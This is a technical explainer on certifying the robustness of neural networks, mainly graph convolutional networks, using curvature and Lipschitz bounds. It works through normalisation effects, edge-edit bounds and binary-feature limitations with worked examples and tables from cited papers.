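The penalty is zero on the boundary, so for every η, d(η) is at most half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point. The dual problem is to choose the η that gives the largest of these lower bounds, d, which certifies a radius of √(2d).

Computing d(η) still requires minimizing the function in brackets over all inputs. The Hessian of this function is I + η∇²f. A curvature bound K keeps the eigenvalues of ∇²f between −K and K, so the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues when η is between 0 and 1/K. The function is then convex, and ordinary gradient methods can find its minimum.

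The certificate is exact if the minimising point for the best η lies on the boundary, because this point is then a real input at the certified distance. One can check this for each input after solving the dual.

For a linear margin, the dual can certify a larger radius than the closed formula. Suppose f falls as 1 − 0.5t with distance t, so the true distance to the boundary is 2, and the computed curvature bound K is 0.4 although the true curvature is 0. The closed formula gives a radius of 1.31. The dual function is d(η) = η − η²/8, which is largest at η = 4, but η can't exceed 1/K = 2.5, so the dual gives a radius of 1.85. If K were 0.25 or less, η = 4 would be allowed and the dual would give the exact answer, 2. Singla and Feizi report the distance from the input to the minimising point, which equals the dual radius when the certificate is exact and is smaller otherwise. In this example,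 with K = 0.4, that distance is 1.25.

Singla and Feizi tested the method on MNIST using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. After ordinary training, the certificate was exact for 2.24% of images on the two-layer network and 0.01% on the four-layer network. After training with a penalty on the curvature bound, these shares rose to 44.17% and 19.53%, although the four-layer network lost three percentage points of accuracy.

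The penalty also greatly affected the radii. The table compares the average radii with those from CROWN, a verifier that encloses each unit's output between two linear functions.

| Layers | Training | Curvature certificate | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 3 | ordinary | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 4 | ordinary | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 1.078 | 0.398 |
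| 4 | curvature penalty | 1.053 | 0.406 |

With a penalty that lowered accuracy by at most one point, the curvature certificate was better at every depth. Without the penalty, it was better only for two layers and practically worthless for four. These radii come from 150 correctly classified images each and cover only the strongest rival class. A complete certificate would need the smallest radius over all nine rivals, since a lower-scoring rival might have a steeper gradient.

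Restricting the curvature bound to a region around the input raised the two-layer network's average radius only from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training, and from 1.57 to 1.60 with the penalty and training on attacked images. For deeper networks, a simple local version did not significantly improve the radius.

### Building the bound layer by layer

The collapse with depth comes from the way K accumulates. Suppose an inner function has Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature K₁, and an outer function has L₂ and K₂. Entesari and colleagues prove that the curvature of the composition is at most

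L₂K₁ + K₂L₁².

The square appears because a second derivative measures the combined effect of two changes to the input, and the inner function can magnify both before they reach the outer one.

Suppose each layer uses tanh and has a weight matrix with spectral norm 2. The curvature bound K is 0.77 × 2 × 2, or about 3.1, for one layer, 18 for two and 86 for three, while the Lipschitz bound L is 2, 4 and 8. As more layers are added, K comes close to quadrupling each time L doubles. If the gradient at the input is small, the second-order radius is about √(2m/K), so each further layer roughly halves it, just as it halves the Lipschitz radius m/L. Multiplying norms therefore still gives loose bounds when the activation is smooth.

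If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvatures add up, and ten tanh layers have a K of at most 7.7. Entesari and colleagues recommend this design because the bound takes little enough compute to penalise at every training step.

They also tighten the bound by fixing one of the two points in the definition of a Lipschitz constant at the input to be certified, since the certificate only compares that input with other points. For tanh at x = 2, the steepest line from that point to another point on the curve has a slope just below 0.582, whereas the global Lipschitz constant is 1. The same idea works for the Lipschitz constant of the gradient.

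The CIFAR-10 experiments compared networks trained with a curvature penalty against Lipschitz-based methods. The last three columns show the percentage of test images that were both correctly classified and certified as robust at each radius.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Lipschitz-based (CRM) | 60.6 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Six layers | curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
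| 1-Lipschitz layers | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| 1-Lipschitz layers | SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

For the six-layer network, the share certified at the largest radius more than doubled. The two versions differ in training and certificate, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. For the 1-Lipschitz network, the gain was smaller, and accuracy fell by four points.

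Image classifiers are also harder to certify because computing the exact norm of a convolution layer takes a lot of computation. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) derives upper bounds that are quick to compute and work for both Lipschitz and curvature certificates. In a network trained on ImageNet, the bounds were mostly within 1.5 times the true norm. A GCN does not need them, because its weight matrices are small and the norm of Â is known.

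*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) goes one order beyond a curvature bound and bounds how fast the Hessian can change. A certificate can then use the Hessian at the input instead of the worst-case Hessian anywhere. The method covers smooth, fully connected networks.

### A curvature bound for a two-layer GCN

For a GCN with a fixed graph, the two-layer case is short enough to derive in full. Let v be the node to be certified, and let w be the output weight vector of the margin, which is the column of W₂ for the predicted class minus the column for the rival. With Z = ÂXW₁, the margin is

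f(X) = Σ_u Σ_j Â_vu w_j σ(Z_uj),

where u runs over the nodes and j over the hidden units. Now move the features in a direction D of length 1. Z then changes at the constant rate E = ÂDW₁, and the second derivative of the margin along D is

Σ_u Σ_j Â_vu w_j σ″(Z_uj) E_uj².

The squares E_uj² add up to ‖ÂDW₁‖², which is at most ‖Â‖₂²·‖W₁‖₂². Replacing every coefficient in front of them by the largest one gives

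K ≤ max|σ″| · max|Â_vu w_j| · ‖Â‖₂² · ‖W₁‖₂².

This argument extends Singla and Feizi's argument for two-layer networks to graphs. Since ‖Â‖₂ = 1, the graph affects the bound only through the largest entry in row v of Â. The argument requires Â to stay fixed, because changing the edges would introduce second derivatives of the degree normalisation.

For node a on the path a–b–c, the largest entry in row a of Â is 0.5. Suppose W₁ has norm 2, the activation is tanh, and w has 16 entries of 0.25 or −0.25, so its length is 1. Then K is at most 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 4 ≈ 0.39. The node-level Lipschitz bound from earlier is about 0.56 × 2 × 1 = 1.13, which certifies a radius of 0.89 for a margin of 1. If the gradient at the input has length 0.5, the curvature bound certifies a radius of 1.32 for the same margin. It certifies a larger radius than the Lipschitz bound for any gradient shorter than about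 0.95.

This advantage comes from spreading the output weights over many hidden units. If w had the same length but only one non-zero entry, K would be four times larger and the radius would fall to 0.86, slightly below the Lipschitz radius. The number of neighbours matters less because, if every node has degree d, the largest entry in a row of Â and the squared length of that row are both 1/d, so extra neighbours lower the bounds on K and L² in the same proportion.

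Only downward curvature can shorten the certified radius. The second derivative of softplus is never negative, so hidden units with positive weights in w can only bend the margin upwards. The maximum in the bound therefore only needs to include units with negative weights. If no weight is negative, the margin is a convex function of the features and the certified radius is m/g. For the running example, with m = 1 and g = 0.5, this is 2. But with several classes, no hidden unit can have a positive weight for every pair of predicted class and rival.

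A limited search found no published or tested curvature certificate for a GNN. The bound above has therefore not been tested experimentally, and how K and g compare in trained GCNs is unknown. Most GCNs use ReLU and would need retraining with a smooth activation. Based on the MNIST results, this training should probably also include a curvature penalty if the network has more than two layers. Even then, binary features remain difficult because the quadratic loss term is already K/2 for a single flip.

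Related work on GNN certificates does not use curvature bounds. The feature-attack bounds of Abbahaddou and colleagues use only first-order information, and Zügner and Günnemann certify ReLU networks, for which K does not exist. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) passes a set containing all allowed inputs through the network and checks whether the predicted class has the highest score in every resulting output.

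### Why measured curvature is not a certificate

*Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists* (Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu, 2026) uses second derivatives of GNNs as a diagnostic. Its graphs are circuits, with logic gates as nodes and connections as edges. The GNNs either classify each gate's type or detect hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a design. The method is meant to let customers compare models they can only query, so it estimates the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, along with several other measures, at sampled inputs.

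For gate classification, the estimated curvature was a poor indicator of how often perturbations changed predictions. GraphSAINT in the table is a GNN trained on sampled subgraphs.

| Network | Estimated curvature | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.05 | 38% |
| GCN | 0.10 | 31% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.68 | 40% |
| GIN | 1.21 | 47% |
| GraphSAINT | 5.56 | 36% |

GraphSAINT had by far the highest curvature but the second-lowest share of changed predictions. This does not contradict the theory, because robustness also depends on the margin and the gradient, and GraphSAINT's average margin was more than twice the GCN's. The curvature estimates were also imprecise, with average relative errors from 0.40 to 1.50 across the tasks when compared with a finite-difference check. Karn and colleagues advise using curvature only as a secondary criterion.

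As with sampled gradients, even an accurate measurement would not give a certificate, since the curvature may be far larger nearby. Take the margin

f(x) = 1 − 2s(20x − 10),

where s is the sigmoid. At x = 0 the margin is almost exactly 1, the slope is about 0.002, and the second derivative is about 0.04. Inserting these values into the formula gives a radius of 7.4, but the prediction already changes at x = 0.5. The true maximum of the second derivative is about 77, which gives a sound radius of 0.16.

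The circuit study has a similar discrepancy in a different measure. For Trojan detection at single gates, it reports an estimated robustness radius of 20 for every sample, but in the same setting, a search limited to perturbations of size 5 changed 84% of the predictions.

Sampled Hessians help check how loose a bound is. Singla and Feizi computed the largest curvature they could find on the test images and compared it with their upper bound. The gap grew with depth in networks trained the ordinary way and was much smaller in networks trained with the curvature penalty.

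### Curvature of the graph itself

The word "curvature" also refers to a property of graphs that is unrelated to a network's second derivatives. The Ollivier–Ricci curvature of an edge compares the neighbours of its two ends. It is 1 minus the average distance that one unit of sand, spread evenly over the neighbours of one end, must travel to end up spread evenly over the neighbours of the other. In a triangle, half the sand is already in place and the other half moves one step, so each edge has curvature 1/2. If one edge joins two separate triangles, the sand travels 5/3 steps on average, so that edge has curvature −2/3, and negative values like this mark bottlenecks.

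In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature*, Tan, Sia and colleagues (2024) apply this measure to an ordinary neural network, treating units as nodes and using the weights to determine edge lengths. They report that MNIST images that withstand stronger attacks produce fewer negatively curved connections. Their averages show this for some networks but barely change with attack strength for the adversarially trained and convolutional ones. They identify robust images by attacking them and provide no certificate.

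Caich and Abbahaddou (2026), in *Local-Global Geometric Insights for Graph Neural Networks via Entropic Curvature*, do prove a bound that contains both a Lipschitz constant and a curvature, but it concerns a different question. Entropic curvature describes how the entropy of a probability distribution behaves as the distribution moves across the graph along shortest paths. If its computable lower bound κ is positive, the average loss on the test nodes differs from the average loss on the training nodes by at most

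σΛ · √(2·Ent/κ).

σ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and Ent measures how far the distribution of test nodes differs from that of training nodes. Λ limits how much the network's outputs can differ between nearby nodes of a fixed graph. The bound therefore concerns generalisation from training nodes to test nodes. It doesn't limit how much a prediction can change when someone alters the features or edges.

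The bound also gives no guarantee for the usual split into separate training and test nodes, because Ent is infinite if a test node has no weight in the training distribution. Caich and Abbahaddou acknowledge this and use overlapping sets in their experiment. They also argue that the sparse, well-connected graphs of standard benchmarks must have negative curvature. For negative curvature, they prove a second bound that grows exponentially with the square of the graph's diameter. With a curvature of −2 and a diameter of 10, the factor multiplying σΛ√Ent is about 380,000, compared with 1 for a curvature of +2.

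## Why does graph normalisation make the bound hard to compute?

The GCN bounds so far assume a fixed graph, so every layer multiplies by the same known matrix Â, whose spectral norm is 1. When an attacker can add or delete edges, Â becomes part of the input, and the bound depends on how much Â can change. This is hard to compute because every entry of Â depends on node degrees, so adding or deleting one edge changes many entries, by amounts that depend on where the edge is.

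### The structural bound

Let H and H′ be the node vectors entering a layer on the original and the altered graph, whose normalised adjacency matrices are Â and Â′. After aggregation they differ by

Â′H′ − ÂH = (Â′ − Â)H + Â′(H′ − H).

The first term is the new damage done by the altered edges in this layer. The second passes on the damage from earlier layers and cannot enlarge it, because Â′ also has norm 1. The weights then stretch both terms by at most ‖W‖₂, and ReLU stretches neither. If F and F′ are the scores of all nodes on the two graphs, adding up the damage over k layers gives

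‖F′ − F‖ ≤ k · ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ · ‖X‖ · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_k‖₂.

*Robustness analysis of graph-based machine learning* (Kenlay, 2022) proves this by induction for features scaled so that each column of X has length 1. In general, ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of X's entries.

This bound contains ‖X‖, unlike the bound for feature changes, because Â multiplies the features, so larger features magnify the effect of any change to Â. In a graph of 1,000 nodes with 20 words each, ‖X‖ is √20,000, or about 141. If Â changes by 0.1 and a two-layer GCN has weight matrices of norm 1, the bound on the change in the scores is 2 × 0.1 × 141, or about 28. Dividing every feature by 20 would lower ‖X‖ to about 7, but the network would need larger weights to produce the same scores.

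To certify one node, we only need the nodes within k steps of it, in either the original or the altered graph. If there are ten such nodes, ‖X‖ is about 14 and the bound falls to 2.8, which is still too large to certify a node whose margin is 1. That would require √2 times the bound to be below 1, so ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ would have to be below 0.025.

Running the network once on the original graph can tighten the bound, because it gives the actual length of each hidden matrix H. The derivation uses the largest possible length instead, which is ‖X‖ times the weight norms. For two layers with weights of norm 1, using the actual length changes the factor 2‖X‖ to ‖X‖ + ‖H₁‖, where H₁ is the output of the first layer. If H₁ is 0.3 times as long as X, the bound shrinks by about a third. This version also covers networks with biases, which can make H longer than ‖X‖ times the weight norms.

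The bound also assumes the worst possible features for the given change in Â. For example, if two nodes with one feature each are joined by an edge, every entry of Â is 1/2 and both nodes receive the average of the two features. Deleting the edge leaves both outputs at 1 if both features are 1, but moves the outputs from 0 to 1 and −1 if the features are 1 and −1. Binary features can't have opposite signs, so this worst case can't occur in the first layer of a network whose inputs are binary word features.

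In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore study the expected change when the features come from a probability distribution. For a single linear layer, they compute it exactly from the matrix that records how the features of different nodes vary together. For deeper networks they have only an upper bound, which uses the worst-case norm ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ for every layer after the first. They also built an attack based on this theory, and its edits changed the node vectors more on average than those of existing attacks. However, an expected change is not a certificate, and neither is the expected robustness of Abbahaddou and colleagues.

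### What one edge does to Â

On the path a–b–c, deleting the edge b–c changes the degrees from 2, 3 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1, and the normalised adjacency matrix becomes

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **b** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry for a and b rises from 0.41 to 0.5, although the edge between them is unchanged. The self-loop of b rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and that of c from 1/2 to 1. The total change ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ is 0.78, whereas deleting the entry without renormalisation would give only 0.41.

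Adding or removing an edge generally changes the degrees of two nodes, and each node's degree appears in every non-zero entry of its row and column in the normalised adjacency matrix. Adding a link to the Cora paper with 168 neighbours slightly lowers the weight of all 168 existing links. An attacker's edits also interact, because two edits at the same node change the same entries.

The path shows that the factor k in the structural bound can be loose too. For two linear layers with weight 1, the relevant matrix is Â². Deleting b–c changes Â by 0.78 and Â² by only 0.82, but the bound is 2 × 0.78 = 1.56.

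The effect of deleting an edge depends mainly on the degrees of the two nodes it connects. In a graph of two connected nodes, deleting the edge turns a matrix with 1/2 in every position into the identity, and ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ is 1. In a complete graph of n nodes, where every pair has an edge, deleting one edge gives a norm of 1/(n − 1), which is about 0.0101 for 100 nodes. A certificate that assumes the same change in Â for every edited edge must assume at least 1 if the two-node case can occur, which is 99 times the actual change in the 100-node complete graph. Even in a complete graph of ten nodes, one deletion changes Â by about 0.11, more than the 0.025 that the margin allowed in the example above.

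Deleting an edge can change Â substantially even if one of its nodes has many neighbours. Kenlay notes that ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ is at least as large as the largest change in any single entry. If a node has only one neighbour, deleting the edge between them raises the node's self-loop entry from 1/2 to 1, so ‖Â′ − Â‖₂ is at least 0.5 however many neighbours the other node has.

For an upper bound, Kenlay adds up the absolute changes in each row of the matrix and takes the largest sum. This is easy to interpret because each row belongs to one node. On the path, the bound is 0.91 instead of 0.78. Kenlay then replaces the exact changes with expressions in the degrees, which causes most of the looseness. This step also requires that no degree doubles, not counting self-loops, so it doesn't cover adding an edge to a node with one neighbour.

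Kenlay tested these bounds on random graphs of 100 nodes and on graphs of proteins, editing 10% of the edges. The degree-based bound was fairly tight when all nodes had similar degrees but could be more than 20 times too large on graphs with a few hubs and many poorly connected nodes. A bound above 2 is uninformative here, because two matrices of norm 1 can't differ by more than 2. The experiments still confirmed the qualitative picture. On the hub-dominated graphs, an attack that searched for harmful edits mostly chose low-degree nodes, whereas a strategy meant to change Â as little as possible chose edges between hubs. On graphs where every node had three neighbours, the attack tended to add edges next to one another.

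The bound is much better if the attacker must preserve all degrees. Kenlay considers rewiring, which deletes the edges u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′. Each node loses one edge and gains one, so only the entries for these four edges change. If all four nodes have degree d, one rewiring changes Â by exactly 2/d, which is 0.02 for a degree of 100. The degree constraint suits networks whose nodes have a fixed number of connections, but an attacker who can delete an edge has no reason to respect it.

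### A bound that scales with the degree

Manir and Oates (2026), in *ASEHybrid*, give a bound for any set of edits. Suppose two graphs differ by at most B edges, and the largest degree is at most c times the smallest. Then

‖Â′ − Â‖₂ ≤ C · B / d_min,

where d_min is the smallest degree, with self-loops, and C depends only on c. Their proof gives C = 1 + √c. It splits the change caused by one edit into the changed edge itself and the two places where the degrees enter. The changed edge contributes at most 1/d_min, and the mean value theorem limits the change in d^(−1/2) to 1/(2·d_min^(3/2)). That theorem needs the steepest slope between the old and the new degree, so d_min has to be the smallest degree in either graph, not just in the original.

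The assumption about the degree ratio matters a great deal. Counting self-loops, the best-connected paper in Cora has degree 169, and papers with one link have degree 2. Adding one link to the best-connected paper makes the ratio 85 and C about 10.2, so the bound is 5.1. Â can never change by more than 2, so the lemma is useless even for a single edit.

A different calculation removes the assumption. Suppose we add an edge between two nodes, and let m be the smaller and m′ the larger of their new degrees. The new edge multiplies the existing entries in a node's row, and again in its column, by √((m − 1)/m) or √((m′ − 1)/m′), and then it puts 1/√(m·m′) in two empty positions. Because Â has norm 1 and both factors are below 1, the rescaling can change it by at most twice the distance of the smaller factor from 1. This gives

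‖Â′ − Â‖₂ ≤ 2(1 − √(1 − 1/m)) + 1/√(m·m′) ≤ 2.2/m.

Deleting an edge reverses this change, with m and m′ as the degrees before the deletion. Several edits can be bounded one after another. Manir and Oates need the ratio because they bound the change in d^(−1/2) and the size of the remaining matrix separately. Their bound therefore takes the steepest slope of d^(−1/2) from the smallest degree and the matrix size from the largest, although that slope and size belong to the same node.

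The table compares both bounds with the true change.

| Deleted edge | True change | Bound with the degree ratio | Bound from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only edge of a two-node graph | 1 | 2.4 | 1.09 |
| b–c on the path a–b–c | 0.78 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| One edge of a star with 100 leaves | 0.51 | 11 | 0.66 |
| One edge of a complete graph of 100 nodes | 0.0101 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

For a new link between Cora's hub and a paper of degree 5, the endpoint bound is 0.21 instead of 5.1. The constant for the whole graph is still not small if the attacker may choose any edge, because the certificate then has to cover the edge whose endpoints have the lowest degrees, where the true change is large.

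Manir and Oates also derive a bound on the output, but it omits the factor for depth. A counterexample is a graph made of two complete graphs of ten nodes each, joined by one edge. The nodes in one half have feature 1, those in the other half have feature 0, and all weights are 1. If we delete the joining edge, the features stay the same at every layer. If we keep it, they slowly even out to about 0.5 at every node. In a deep enough network, the outputs with and without the edge differ by about 71% of the input's length, but the stated bound is only 20%. Multiplying the bound by the number of layers, as in Kenlay's version, corrects it.

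### Why derivatives and convex relaxations struggle

For image classifiers, a derivative can often be used to estimate the effect of a change. When edges are added or removed, the derivative of d^(−1/2) gives poor estimates where the changes are large. When a degree d falls from 2 to 1, d^(−1/2) rises from 0.71 to 1, but the tangent at 2 predicts only 0.88. When the degree falls from 100 to 99, the tangent is almost exact.

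The slope of d^(−1/2) has absolute value d^(−3/2)/2, and its second derivative is ¾·d^(−5/2). The slope is thus 1,000 times steeper at degree 1 than at degree 100, and the second derivative is 100,000 times larger. A curvature bound over the edges would have to cover the lowest degree the attacker can produce, which would loosen it even more than it loosens a Lipschitz bound.

Self-loops prevent normalisation from being discontinuous. Suppose two nodes share an edge of weight w and have no self-loops or other edges. Both have degree w, so the normalised entry is w/√(w·w), which is 1 for every positive w and 0 when w is zero. Because of this jump, no finite Lipschitz constant exists. With self-loops, the degrees are 1 + w and the entry is w/(1 + w), whose slope is never above 1.

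Many certification methods let each edge take any weight between 0 and 1, then search for the worst case with continuous optimisation. A solver could find the minimum margin if the margin were a convex function of these weights, but the normalised entry A_ij/√(d_i·d_j) isn't convex. In the two-node example, the entry is w/(1 + w) for edge weight w. At w = 1/2 it equals 1/3, but a convex function could be at most 1/4 there, the average of its values at w = 0 and w = 1.

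The same entry is convex in the weight of a different edge. If i and j keep their edge and j gains another edge of weight t, the entry is 1/√(2(2 + t)). An entry can thus be concave in one direction and convex in another even before the network multiplies it by anything, so a search for the worst case can miss it. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, avoid the problem by optimising over the entries of Â, with constraints derived from the attacker's budget.

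Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2024), in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features*, keep the normalisation and bound its possible values. Uncertain edges give each node a range of possible degrees, and over this range they replace the inverse square root with an approximation that has a proven error bound. The accuracy again depends on the degrees. The best straight line is within 0.019 of d^(−1/2) for degrees between 1 and 2, but the error grows to 0.14 between 1 and 10. Between 91 and 100, a range of the same width, the error is only about 0.00004.

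### What other normalisations would gain and lose

If the neighbours' vectors are summed without normalisation, the effect of changing an edge is simple to describe. Adding or removing one edge changes two entries of A by 1, so ‖A′ − A‖₂ is 1 for every edge of every graph, and the aggregation is linear in the edges. But the matrix no longer has norm 1, so each later layer can multiply the resulting error by up to the norm of the altered adjacency matrix, which is at least about 13 on Cora. Dividing A by a fixed number, such as the largest degree, brings the norm back to at most 1. On Cora, however, this would give each link a weight of about 0.006, so papers with few links would receive almost nothing from their neighbours.

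Taking the mean confines the effect of an edge to two rows of the matrix, since each node divides only by its own degree. If a node has degree m with the edge in place, the absolute changes in its row add up to 2/m, whatever the degrees of its neighbours. The rows still sum to 1, so no layer can enlarge the largest change at any node. For k layers, the vector of every node therefore changes by at most

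k · (2/m) · max‖x_u‖ · ‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_k‖₂,

where m is the smaller degree at the ends of the edited edge and x_u is the feature vector of node u. With two layers, weights of norm 1, m = 10 and 20 words per node, this is 1.8, whether the graph has a thousand nodes or a million. The drawback is the larger Euclidean constant of the mean on graphs with unequal degrees.

Several verification methods for uncertain edges have used the mean instead of the symmetric normalisation because the two matrices have similar spectra. Ladner and colleagues object that this leaves the original GCN unverified. The matrices have identical eigenvalues, but the two networks' scores differ. On the path, node b gives each neighbour a weight of 1/3 under the mean and 0.41 under the symmetric normalisation, so a positive margin in one network doesn't guarantee one in the other. The certificate is valid only if the deployed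 network also uses the mean.

Another option is to store the degrees of the original graph and keep dividing by them after an edit. Editing the edge u–v then affects only its own two entries, and Â changes by exactly 1/√(d_u·d_v). Deleting b–c on the path changes Â by 0.41 instead of 0.78, and deleting the edge of the two-node graph changes it by 0.5 instead of 1. Since deletions only lower non-negative entries, the norm stays at most 1. Additions can raise it, because the stored degrees do not grow with the new edges. For example, joining two isolated nodes of stored degree 1 gives a matrix with four ones, whose norm is 2. The method also needs degrees from a trustworthy original graph, which may not exist if the attacker altered the graph before anyone recorded it.

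When edges have continuous weights, a Lipschitz bound with respect to the adjacency matrix is more natural. In *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026) train GNNs to decide how a regulator should support banks linked by debts, where each edge weight is an amount of money. They derive separate bounds for changes to the node features and to the edge weights. Their guarantees still depend on the smallest and largest degrees and the choice of aggregation.

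### Normalising the node vectors

Many GNNs also rescale the node vectors between layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each node vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation rescales each feature separately, using its mean and standard deviation over many nodes. Graph normalisation does the same over the nodes of one graph. PairNorm subtracts the average node vector and then divides all the vectors by a common measure of their spread.

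Graph normalisation layers divide their input by a statistic of that input, which can be close to zero. Suppose a graph has two nodes, each with a single feature, and the features are t and −t. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is |t|, so graph normalisation returns 1 and −1 when t is positive, and −1 and 1 when t is negative. Moving t from −0.001 to 0.001 swaps the outputs, and so can an even smaller move, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. *LipsFormer* (2023) makes the same point about layer normalisation, whose derivatives grow without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

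In practice, the layers divide by √(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation and ε is a small constant, often 0.00001. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this makes the Lipschitz constant finite again, but still very large. For layer normalisation, *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a bound of N/√ε times the largest learned scale factor, where N is the number of entries in the vector. With N = 16 and a scale factor of 1, this is about 5,060. The factor N is unnecessary in the Euclidean norm, because subtracting the mean never increases the distance between two inputs and the division multiplies it by at most 1/√ε. The constant is therefore about 316 per layer. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) derives a bound for the maximum norm and describes it as loose.

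Two such layers contribute a factor of 100,000, and a node with margin 1 would have a certified radius of about 0.000007 even if everything else had a constant of 1. A larger ε lowers the constant and barely changes the outputs when the features vary enough. With ε = 0.1, the constant is 3.2, and features with a standard deviation of 1 shrink by only 5%. However, the layer would no longer scale features that hardly vary up to a standard deviation near 1.

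A local bound can also avoid the region where the standard deviation is near zero. If a feature has standard deviation s over n nodes, a change of Euclidean size R can lower s by at most R/√n, so the constant of graph normalisation within that distance is at most 1/(s − R/√n). For s = 1, n = 100 and R = 0.5, this is 1.05, compared with 316 for the global bound. The local bound is loose only for features that are nearly constant across the graph, such as hidden units that are off at almost every node.

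Normalisation across nodes also makes the bound harder to compute, because a change at one node shifts the mean and standard deviation used to normalise every node in the layer, including nodes it has no path to. To certify a node in a plain two-layer GCN, we could ignore everything more than two steps away, but with graph normalisation or PairNorm we have to include the whole graph. Layer normalisation doesn't have this problem, since it normalises each node separately.

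Manir and Oates's stability bound does not cover the network they propose, partly because the network uses normalisation. It applies layer normalisation to its inputs and PairNorm after its first graph layer, but the bound covers only weight matrices, multiplication by Â and activations with Lipschitz constant 1. The network also computes some of its input features from the edges, so editing the edges changes inputs that the bound holds fixed.

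Frozen statistics remove these difficulties. After training, batch normalisation usually stops computing the mean and standard deviation from its input and uses stored averages from the training data. It then multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, and the multiplication can be absorbed into the neighbouring weight matrix before computing its spectral norm. A stored standard deviation of 0.5 contributes a factor of 2, and one of 0.01 contributes a factor of nearly 100. *LipsFormer* instead only subtracts the mean, which is also linear. It treats the Lipschitz constant of this step as 1, which is a good approximation for long vectors, but a certificate would need the exact value.

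## Why do discrete inputs make these bounds weak?

Even with a fixed graph and an exact Lipschitz constant, a certificate can fail because the smallest change to a binary input is large. Each flip changes one entry by 1, so flipping k entries moves the input a Euclidean distance of √k. A certified radius covers k flips only if it is greater than √k.

In the running example with margin 1, the Lipschitz radius of 0.5 covers no flips. The curvature bound K = 0.4 gives a radius of 1.31, which covers one flip but not two, since two flips move the input a distance of √2, about 1.41. With K = 0.1 the radius is 1.71, enough for two flips. A budget of twelve changed words needs a radius above √12, about 3.46.

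The bounds are slightly weaker for edges because adding or removing an undirected edge changes two entries of the adjacency matrix A. Flipping k edges is therefore a change of length √(2k), so a radius of 1.31 in the entries of A doesn't cover even one flip, which has length √2 ≈ 1.41.

Rescaling the features to make flips shorter doesn't help, because the first-layer weights would have to grow by the same factor.

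### How the norm changes the count

The size of k flips is √k in the Euclidean norm, k in the sum of absolute changes, and 1 in the maximum norm. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm, so the norm with the largest radius doesn't necessarily cover the most flips.

Suppose the margin is linear in the features and equals 1 at the current input, and flipping feature i lowers it by w_i. Its Lipschitz constant is then the largest w_i for the sum of absolute changes, the Euclidean length of w for the Euclidean norm, and the sum of all w_i for the maximum norm. The table shows how many flips each norm certifies for two choices of w.

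| Effects of the flips | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 features with 0.09 each | 11 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| One feature with 0.45, 16 with 0.05 each | 2 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

A bound based on the sum of absolute changes is exact when all flips matter equally, but when one feature dominates, it counts every flip as being as harmful as the worst one. The Euclidean norm gives a better bound in that case, though it still certifies only 4 of the 11 safe flips.

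The maximum norm is almost useless for binary inputs. Any two of them are at most distance 1 apart, so a certified radius above 1 would cover every possible combination of flips, and the network would have to give every binary input the same label.

None of these norms distinguishes additions from deletions, although a paper with 20 of Cora's 1,433 words can have only 20 words deleted but 1,413 added. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, argue that balls in all three norms are unsuited to discrete data, and they give the attacker separate budgets for additions and deletions.

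### Points that no attacker can reach

A Lipschitz bound covers every point in a ball, including inputs in which a word occurs half a time or −0.3 times. The network may behave badly at such points even if it is perfectly stable on real inputs. Consider the function

c · (ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(x − 1)).

The function f(x) = c·min(x, 1 − x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and rises to c/2 at x = ½. Flipping a binary input x therefore never changes the output, but the Lipschitz constant is c. If the margin is 1 − f(x) and c is 100, the certified radius at either binary input is 0.01, too small to cover a flip, which changes x by 1.

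A tighter method such as LipSDP can't improve this radius, because 0.01 is the true distance to the decision boundary. The certificate is correct for continuous inputs but is of little use for judging robustness to flips.

Two networks can agree on every binary input and still have different Lipschitz constants. For example, the functions x and x¹⁰ agree at 0 and 1, but their Lipschitz constants between those points are 1 and 10. Training on binary features does not directly favour the function with the smaller constant.

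When the margin is linear, the Euclidean bound also certifies too few flips for this reason. In the first row of the table, a ball of radius 1 contains the input with all 100 features moved by 0.1. That input lowers the margin by 0.9, ten times as much as any single flip. With d features, the Euclidean bound can overstate the effect of one flip by a factor of up to √d, or about 38 for Cora's 1,433 word features.

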